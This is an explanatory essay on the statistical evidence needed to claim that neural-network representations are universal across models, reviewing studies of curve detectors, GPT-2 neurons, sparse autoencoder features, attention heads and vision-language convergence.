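# Statistical standards for claiming a representational property is universal across models

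## What it means to call a representation universal

In the study of neural networks, universality is the idea that networks trained separately develop similar internal representations. It matters because researchers can examine only a few networks in detail and want their findings to hold for the others. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay routinely cited for the idea, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in any network, but that if it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important networks to study. Olsson and colleagues noted in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that work on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, often implicitly assumes some kind of universality.

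A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it. In an image classifier, one neuron might have a high activation when there is a vertical edge in a certain part of the picture and an activation of zero otherwise. The list of all the activations in a layer is the network's representation of that input. A layer of 4,096 neurons gives a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, starting from random values. A number called the seed determines those random values, and training again with a different seed gives another copy of the same design.

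A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case. Researchers often prefer directions because many neurons are hard to interpret individually. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, very often a direction, that both predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects how the network handles it. A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they carry out a computation.

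### Three questions inside one claim

A universality claim is the claim that a property found in some neural networks holds across a wider class of networks, called the model population. Assessing it requires knowing what recurs, in which networks, and how often. Papers tend to treat these as one question, and a careful answer to one part can hide the fact that the others are unanswered.

A claim of universality may concern an algorithm, a feature or a geometry, and networks can share one of these without sharing the others. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group into a third. The elements of a group can be represented as matrices, so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements, and a group has several basic families of such matrices. Across seven groups and two architectures,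 with four seeds each, they concluded that every network followed the same algorithm, which turns the two inputs into matrices, multiplies them and reads off the answer. But the particular features varied. When they trained networks from 50 seeds on the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects, the networks differed in which families of matrices they used and in how many.

In modular addition, the evidence for universality changed with the unit of comparison. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by, say, 59, and networks solve it by placing each number on a circle. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with different kinds of attention then compute the answer differently. "Clock" networks add the two angles, while "Pizza" networks add the two points as vectors. This looked like a counterexample to universality. In *On the geometry and topology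 of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's group had released, pooled all the neurons that share a frequency, and examined the shape their joint activity traces out over every pair of inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation and the shape was the same disc, so the apparent counterexample became evidence for universality. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, traced out a torus instead. The 2025 paper places disc and torus in one class of shapes because the disc is a projection of the torus. This grouping is mathematically sound, but it makes universality easier to find by loosening the standard of sameness.

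*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers a two-layer transformer and the small language model Pythia-70m, loosens it differently. It counts models trained from two different seeds as having the same features if some rotation of activation space brings the feature directions of one onto those of the other. Features should then look universal when activations are compared after alignment, but not when weights are compared. This proposal is reasonable because many layers have no preferred set of axes, but it needs a safeguard. Any two equally large sets of mutually perpendicular directions can be matched exactly by a rotation or reflection, so a good match means little until it is compared with the match between unrelated networks.

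Geometry can also mean which inputs a network represents as similar, and this can be compared across networks without matching directions. The course notes *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) distinguish findings that different networks represent the same inputs as similar from findings that their neurons respond to the same patterns. Two networks could have exactly the same similarities between inputs even if no neuron in one responded to the same patterns as a neuron in the other.

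The model population is the part of a universality claim most often left unstated. It can range from retrained copies of one design to all language models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a long overview of theoretical work, collects reports of similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures, training data and even kinds of input, but notes that the range of settings in which this happens, and its extent, are not fully known. It lists finding the largest range of settings over which convergence holds as an open problem. Even a solid result from 50 seeds of one design does not help solve that problem.

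A property's prevalence is the share of the model population that has it. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a universal feature as one that "reliably forms across different models and tasks", but does not specify a prevalence. "Reliably" could mean in all networks, in nearly all, or only more often than chance, and evidence that a feature forms more often than chance can be far too weak to show that it forms in all networks.

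### Weak and strong universality

Researchers usually call universality claims weak or strong. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define weak universality as convergence in the algorithms or recurring computational patterns that networks implement, even when the networks encode them in different internal representations. Strong universality is the further claim that the representations themselves converge towards a shared canonical form. They conclude that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version across models, tasks and scales. The strong version has less support. Researchers usually argue for it with numerical measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

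This is a firmer judgement than the field had two years earlier. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) treated features and circuits separately, and described the results as mixed for circuits and inconclusive for features.

The terms "strong universality" and "weak universality" have not been used consistently, however. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) used strong universality to mean that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality to mean that models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Bereska and Gavves used nearly the same wording in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), and likewise reported evidence only for the weak form. A feature found in every network inspected would be evidence for strong universality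 under the 2023 definitions, but the 2026 survey lists recurring features among the evidence for weak universality.

The difference affects whether findings from one model can be applied to another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) assumes weak universality in order to treat results from Llama 3.1-8B, a publicly available model, as indicative of Anthropic's proprietary ones. It takes weak universality to mean that different models, given similar constraints, end up with similar features. But under Bereska and Gavves's definition, the specific features may vary with the seed, so the inference would not be justified. Barez and colleagues also warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete account of one model may fail to generalise. Stating what recurs is safer than relying on either label. Neither label specifies prevalence, so a claim of strong universality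 can leave open whether the property appears in half of all networks or nearly all of them.

### The curve detectors

In the founding case, Olah and colleagues studied neurons in an early layer of the vision model InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, images optimised to excite the neurons show curves, artificial curves excite them while straight lines do not, and neurons with weights set by hand to implement the proposed algorithm largely reproduce their behaviour.

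All this evidence came from one network, and the evidence across networks was much thinner. The essay shows curve detectors from four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and does the same for a less intuitive feature, the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The text also mentions InceptionV3, networks trained on a dataset of places instead of ImageNet, and some plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. It gives no similarity score, no criterion for counting a neuron in a new network as a curve detector, and no count of the networks inspected.

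"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" lists universality as the third of three "speculative" claims and states that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". Olah and colleagues wanted to see several features characterised in depth, then a rigorous demonstration that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form across many models, with the same weights connecting them. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies, for example, could be highly correlated but still differ in important ways. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but left it to further work to show whether a few low-level features were "the exception or the rule".

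The follow-up, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), greatly strengthened the case for InceptionV1 but did little for the other models. It reports that every vision model the team had explored in detail contains curve-detecting neurons, but its experiments concentrate on ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. The most laborious experiment, in which Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, examined a single neuron. The paper also observes that curve detectors in many models respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve. Nobody would have included this response in the definition of a curve detector, so finding it across models is better evidence of a common mechanism than finding neurons that fit the same label. The team planned three articles on curve neurons, covering their behaviour, their circuits and a comparison between models. Distill, the journal that ran the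 series, lists the first two but no comparison between models.

Olah and colleagues traced the idea to earlier work on "convergent learning". In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks closely based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation images and paired each neuron in one network with the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. They concluded that some features form reliably, while others appear in one network but not another. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks span similar subspaces even though the individual neurons differ.

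The 2015 design is better in one respect, because Li and colleagues compared all the neurons in a layer, which made failures to match as visible as successes. A researcher who starts from a striking feature and looks for it in other models learns whether it recurs, but not how typical it is. But four seeds of one architecture are a much narrower sample than several different architectures.

### What chance alone would produce

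Li and colleagues paired each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in the other, choosing from many candidates (96 in the first layer). Even if the two networks had nothing in common, the highest of 96 correlations would be higher than a typical one. A matched correlation of 0.3 may therefore be no sign of similarity. Testing this requires a null baseline, the score expected when the property or relationship is absent.

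The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the property were absent. By convention, researchers often count a result as a pass when the p-value is below 5%. A permutation test estimates this probability by shuffling the data. Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 images, and a researcher scores how similar their representations are. The researcher then scrambles which image in one network is paired with which image in the other, recomputes the score, and does this 999 times. If nine of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%, where the added ones count the real arrangement.

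A low p-value does not give the probability that the property is absent or measure how similar the networks are. With enough images, even a very faint resemblance will pass the test. The result also depends on what "absent" means. Shuffling images destroys every relationship between the two networks, so two networks that share only a sensitivity to brightness could easily pass. Olah's worry about fur and dogs is the same kind of problem, and more shuffling would not remove it.

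Running many tests creates a further problem, known as multiple comparisons. When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% level gives a false pass one time in twenty. Across twenty independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false pass just below 5%. The same arithmetic applies whenever researchers try many layers, neurons or similarity measures and report the best result.

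Chance matches are a particular problem for claims of the form "every network we examined has one". If an unrelated neuron passes a lenient test 5% of the time, and a layer has 96 independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95<sup>96</sup>, or 99.3%. Four such networks would all appear to have the neuron 97% of the time, even if none did. Curve detectors avoid this problem, at least in InceptionV1, where ten neurons jointly cover the orientations and each has passed several kinds of test. The strictness of those tests protects against chance matches, and a count of four networks out of four adds no further protection.

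### From a clean record to a prevalence

Suppose now that the test is sound and every network tested passes. Let *p* be the prevalence of the property, and suppose the researcher draws *n* networks independently and at random from the model population. The chance that all *n* have the property is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were so low that this chance fell below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, and on the usual convention one rules such values out. The values that remain satisfy *p*<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.05, so the lowest of them is

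*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This is the one-sided 95% lower limit on prevalence.

| Networks tested, all of them passing | Lower limit on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

*Zoom In* shows a feature in four out of four networks, but that result is compatible with more than half of all vision networks lacking the feature. Showing a prevalence of at least 95% takes 59 networks without an exception (58 fall just short). For larger samples without exceptions, the lower limit on prevalence is roughly 1 − 3/*n*, so halving the share of networks that might lack the property means doubling the sample. If one network lacks the property, the number needed to show 95% rises from 59 to 93.

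These figures can seem harsh because the p-values are so small. If none of four networks had the property, the chance that all four would pass independent tests at the 5% level would be 0.05<sup>4</sup>, about six in a million. Four passes are therefore overwhelming evidence that at least one of the four has the property. They are hardly any evidence about untested networks, and a universality claim is mostly about those. Olah and colleagues could cite other evidence besides the count, such as the accepted fact that the first layer of vision networks learns simple edge filters, and the existence of curve-sensitive cells in biological vision. These are reasons to find universal curve detectors plausible, and they don't depend on the results from the four networks.

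The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that the test never passes a network that lacks the property. It applies to the share of networks that would *pass*, which can be higher than the share that have the property. With the lenient test above, nearly every network passes by luck, so a clean record is compatible with a prevalence of zero. The bound also assumes independent draws, but models that share a developer, a training recipe or a parent model provide less information than the same number of independent models.

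Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet. Researchers chose AlexNet, VGG19 and the rest because they were well known and available, and no list exists of all the vision networks they could have sampled. Seeds are the exception, because researchers do draw them at random from a well-defined population. In the 50 runs that Chughtai and colleagues trained on the reordering group, no network used the six-dimensional family of matrices. The same reasoning, applied to a property that never appeared, gives an upper limit of about 6% on how often networks of that design, trained that way, would use it.

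## Neurons and attention heads in retrained copies of one model

Universality is easiest to find among retrained copies of one model, because they share an architecture and usually training data. A neuron that doesn't recur among them is unlikely to recur among models that differ in more ways, but one that does may still be specific to that model's design.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons in copies of OpenAI's GPT-2. A Stanford group had already trained five copies of the small version and five of the medium version, each from a different random seed. Gurnee and colleagues chose copies with the same architecture and data to have "the most favorable experimental conditions" for universality, hoping to set a rough bound on how much models with larger differences would have in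 common.

The researchers ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the five copies. They took one copy as the reference and computed the correlation between the activations of each of its neurons and those of every neuron in the other four. The medium version has 98,304 neurons, which makes about 39 billion pairs. For each reference neuron, they kept only the highest correlation in each of the other copies.

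To get a baseline, they scrambled the other copies' layers. They multiplied the activations in each layer by a random matrix, which replaces every neuron with a random blend of all the neurons in that layer, and again took the highest correlation. A neuron's excess correlation is then

excess = average over the four copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among blends).

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

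| Model | Neurons | Share that are universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The figure for GPT-2 medium is calculated from the count of 1,253 neurons, although the paper also gives it as 1.23%.

Most of the universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, and many are easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, and others to a position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as places in Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron that responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Interpretability played no part in selecting these neurons, so the fact that many are interpretable is good evidence that the matches are real.

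### How the count depends on the cut-off

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. A year later, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on copies of GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens of text. They used three cut-offs at each of three points in training, and found these shares of universal neurons:

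| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Moving the cut-off by 0.1 roughly halves or doubles the share, while tripling the amount of training raises it by only about a fifth. The trend over training is the same at every cut-off, so it is more robust than any of the percentages.

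At a cut-off of 0.5, the final share of 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% from 2024. The smaller text sample and earlier stopping point may explain part of the gap, but the counting rule also changed. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's excess over four copies and then applied the cut-off, whereas Nandan and colleagues applied the cut-off to each pair of copies and then averaged the four shares. A neuron with excesses of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 averages 0.475, so it fails under the 2024 rule but passes in one of four pairs under the 2025 rule. Because far more neurons lie below the cut-off than above it, counting by pairs will tend to give a higher share.

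Nandan and colleagues also found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. This is useful to know about training, but it adds no evidence across seeds because the three checkpoints come from the same run. Their most striking result is that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. Taken at face value, this would mean about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need replication.

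### The best match among thousands

Sampling noise adds very little to the correlation found by choosing the best of 98,304 candidates. If the neurons were unrelated and the tokens independent, the highest of 98,304 correlations over 100 million tokens would be about 0.0004. Even if repetition in the text made the sample effectively a thousand times smaller, the highest correlation would be only about 0.014.

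Partial resemblance is more of a concern, because two neurons that respond to different but overlapping sets of words are correlated, and the more candidates there are, the closer the nearest one is likely to be. Gurnee and colleagues accounted for this by also taking the best match among the blends, so that both sides of the subtraction are best matches from the same number of candidates.

But subtracting the baseline also changes what the score measures. A random blend of a layer's neurons keeps the layer's information without assigning it to particular neurons, so the baseline is very different from an unrelated network. Suppose a neuron's best match is 0.9 among real neurons and 0.45 among blends. Its excess is 0.45, so it fails, even though it has a close counterpart in the other copies. A neuron with best matches of 0.6 and 0.05 has an excess of 0.55 and passes. The 95% or more of neurons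 that fail may include many whose information is present in every copy.

Best matching also allows several neurons to share a counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. So the 1,253 universal neurons could represent far fewer universal features.

### What the percentage supports

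The 1 to 5% figure is the share of neurons in one copy, not prevalence, which is a share of networks. For any single neuron, the sample is four other copies. Even if the neuron had a match in all four, the lower limit on the share of retrained copies with a match would be 47%. Testing more neurons or using more text would not raise that limit. However, a universal neuron's best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar copy than in the least similar one, so a fifth comparison would probably give a similar overall share.

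The share of universal neurons varies by model design. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which would explain why GPT-2 medium has a lower share than GPT-2 small. However, Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share. The training recipe doesn't explain the pattern either, because the two GPT-2 models have the same training dataset and the same rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The 2024 paper treats GPT-2 small as an outlier and leaves the question open. It covers three designs with one reference copy of each, which is hardly enough to settle it.

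The result is more informative as a bound. If at least 95% of neurons have no clear counterpart even in a copy with the same architecture and data, a claim that neurons in general are universal across language models is very hard to sustain. Gurnee and colleagues, whose title refers only to the exceptions, drew nearly this conclusion, taking the result as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does.

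Some patterns recurred across models even without matching individual neurons. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of next tokens become more common after about the halfway point of the network. In the last layers, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that lower such probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern describes how neurons are distributed over layers, so it can hold even if no neuron in one model corresponds to a neuron in another.

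### Do sparse autoencoder features recur?

If neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, directions in activation space may be a better one. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope that each of these directions, called features, represents one concept.

Since 2025, several groups have trained autoencoders from different seeds on the same activations from one language model and compared their dictionaries. Because only the autoencoder's seed changes, these experiments test whether training produces similar dictionaries each time. If it doesn't, a comparison of dictionaries from two language models will understate how similar the models are. The two models could still be different even if training is repeatable.

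An early report, in an appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), described training as robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, then trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that writes it back. Only 42% of features met this standard. In a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

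The share of features that fail to recur depends on how many autoencoders are compared. With two autoencoders, 58% of the features in one were missing from the other. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all eight others. Many of the unshared features were also easy to interpret, so a clear interpretation does not guarantee that a feature will recur.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued against this pessimism. They reported a consistency of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because it is the average cosine over matched pairs, not the share of features that recur. They also searched over training settings and kept the one with the highest consistency across three runs. This is a fair way to show that high consistency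 is attainable, but it gives a poor estimate of what a typical autoencoder achieves. Their breakdown by frequency is more informative, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

In a more recent experiment, the largest of this kind, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a reference run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match with a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The mean recurrence rate was 75%. For a feature that recurred in all 95 other runs, the lower limit on prevalence would be 97%, compared with 47% for a GPT-2 neuron with matches in all four other copies. But the population is much narrower, consisting of autoencoders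 of one design, trained on one layer of one language model, with the data in the same order.

A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard of sameness, since it allows an angle of 46 degrees, but chance matches would fall far below it. GPT-2's activations at this point have 768 dimensions, and the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran the whole procedure on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed. As with the neurons, then, the cut-off reflects a judgement about how similar two features must be to count as the same, and has little to do with excluding chance matches. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the stable share fell for every type of autoencoder they tried.

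Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older type, which penalises total activation and sets no fixed number of active features, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at a similar level of sparsity. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variance instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose had also found the older type more stable, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. The measure may explain part of the disagreement, because the older type had many rarely active features in Song and colleagues' experiments, and these lower an average over the whole dictionary.

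Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, but the 2026 experiment suggests that much of it comes from the choice of axes. Unstable features rarely recur individually, but together they span a similar region of activation space in each run. Li and colleagues found the same pattern among neurons in vision networks in 2015. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of axes describe a plane equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues concede that the example does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

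### Attention heads in retrained copies

Attention heads are easier to compare than neurons or features. For every token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. These weights refer to positions in the text, so they mean the same thing in every copy and need no alignment.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and 5 copies of each with twelve. To compare two heads, they flattened each head's attention weights on a prompt into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors, averaged over 100 prompts. A head's stability is the score of its best match in the same layer of another copy, averaged over the copies. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability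 was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Stability also dipped in the middle layers of other configurations, and the dip was larger in models with more layers.

When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, the number of candidates in this model rose from 8 to 64. Scores rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool. The increase was small because the best match for most heads was at a similar depth.

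A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a null baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so even heads that do quite different things have a positive cosine. Consider one head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and another that always attends to the previous token (or to itself, at the first token). For a prompt of *n* tokens, their cosine is √(*H*<sub>*n*</sub>/*n*), where *H*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. This gives 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens. Some of the fall may instead reflect a lower baseline for longer prompts. The dip in the middle layers is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares layers on the same prompts, though the baseline could still differ between layers.

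They also found that heads became substantially more stable in the deeper models when training used AdamW, a version of the standard Adam optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed. A training setting can therefore change how universal a model's heads appear while having little effect on performance, and a result from copies trained with Adam may not hold for copies trained with AdamW.

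### Five ways to share a mechanism

Attention patterns are only one basis for saying that two heads are the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five "axes of correspondence" along which a claim about one model might hold for another. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by several criteria at once, such as gene expression, function and connections. Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token.

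| Axis | What two models must share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Not tested |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components form | Highly consistent |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth, of the components | Limited consistency |
| Relational | How the components connect to others | Not tested |
| Configurational | The region of weight space or activation space | Not tested |

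Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the other axes as further grounds for comparison. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, are similar across models on several of these axes. They exist in models of many sizes, form along similar trajectories in training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. They also depend on a previous-token head, which gives them a shared relation to another component.

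The experiment used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through the models at 16 checkpoints and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token. A model's score at each checkpoint was the highest average among its heads.

Heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in scores. Score trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

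The correlations overstate how similar the trajectories are, because any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints fall at or before step 1,000. If one model's score jumped from zero to its final level at step 256 and another's did so at step 1,000, their trajectories would still have a correlation of 0.76 across the 16 checkpoints. The shared onset between roughly steps 500 and 2,000, out of 143,000, is stronger evidence of similarity. The higher peaks in larger models may partly reflect their number of heads, since the maximum is taken over 384 heads in the 410M model and only 24 in the 14M model.

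Position was much less regular. In the six-layer 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Agreement between sizes was low, apart from some tendency to peak in the middle layers. Across all models, attention to the previous token declined with depth (coefficient −0.11, standard error 0.005), but this is an average trend, and two copies can both follow it while having their strongest heads in different layers. The positional results also changed when Trott measured attention to the previous token relative to a head's attention to the current token, while the developmental results stayed essentially the same.

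The time at which previous-token heads form is thus a good candidate for universality, but their location is a poor one. The conclusion about location also depends on how precisely it is specified. Layers 3 and 4 of six are both near the middle, so a claim about relative depth could hold even if a claim about the exact layer fails. Trott measured where the heads attend but not how this affects the model's predictions, so whether they do the same job in each model remains open.

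Trott anticipated the objection that such simple heads, in such closely related models, are too easy a case, and replied that if generalisation is a realistic aim, it should succeed here first. An easy case is reasonable for a first test, but it limits what the result supports. If all nine seeds of one size develop the heads on schedule, the lower limit on prevalence among retrained copies of that size is 72%. Pooling the four sizes gives 36 models, but they all belong to one family, so they are not 36 independent draws from the population of language models. Trott also points out that existing language models are not a representative sample of the possible ones, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

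## Convergence of vision and language models: chance agreement and the choice of layers

Some universality claims extend beyond retrained copies of one model to models with different architectures and even different kinds of training data, such as images and text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, images and captions are shadows of the same world, and models trained on either will represent that world increasingly alike as they improve.

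The hypothesis is about a trend, so it does not specify what share of models are similar at any given time. Huh and colleagues restrict it to models that do well on many tasks, and accept that specialised systems, such as those that predict protein structures, might not converge. Testing the hypothesis means checking whether more capable models are more similar, using a measure of similarity that doesn't rise with model size for other reasons. The main dispute since 2024 has been whether the usual measures meet this requirement.

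### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best solution if one exists, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that certain learners converge to the same table of similarities between inputs, but only in an idealised world where observations lose no information about events. Captions lose information about images, so the case for real models depends mostly on experiments.

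The first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks they solved, counting a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. However, 49 of the models were small networks of one design, ResNet-18, trained with the same objective on different collections of images, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, a newer and often much larger design. If most of the capable models were transformers, their shared design may partly explain why their representations were similar.

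The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Each vision model processed the images, each language model processed the captions, and the researchers measured how much the two models agreed on which items were similar. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain. In a further test, longer and more detailed captions gave higher scores, as one would expect if missing information in the captions had lowered the scores.

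CLIP models, which train on images paired with captions, had higher scores than the other vision models. They make up 6 of the 17 vision models in the comparison, counting versions later fine-tuned on image labels. Because they had already learned from text, their similarity to language models is poor evidence that vision and language converge when trained separately. The other 11 vision models are more informative. They include the DINOv2 and MAE models, which learn from images alone.

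### Two ways to measure similarity

The two models in a comparison usually have different numbers of neurons, and their neurons have no natural pairing. The usual solution is to compare relationships between inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each model that gives the similarity of every pair of inputs. In the simplest version, each entry is the dot product of the two inputs' representations after subtracting the model's average representation. If *K* is one model's table and *L* is the other's, then

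CKA = Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub>*L*<sub>*ij*</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup> × Σ *L*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>2</sup>),

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*. This is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. Because every pair of inputs counts, CKA is known as a global measure.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. For each input *i*, it takes the *k* inputs that are closest in the first model, *N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*), and the *k* that are closest in the second, *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*). The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

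mKNN = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>X</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*)| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of inputs. Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10, so a score of 0.16 means that an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours had 1.6 items in common on average.

They first tried CKA and found "a very weak trend", even among models trained on the same kind of data. They then switched to nearest neighbours, reasoning that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The reason is sensible, and they reported the switch openly. But they chose the measure after seeing another give a weak result, which makes the trend less surprising than if they had chosen a single measure in advance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) raises the related objection that the link between performance and similarity in the 2024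 results is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

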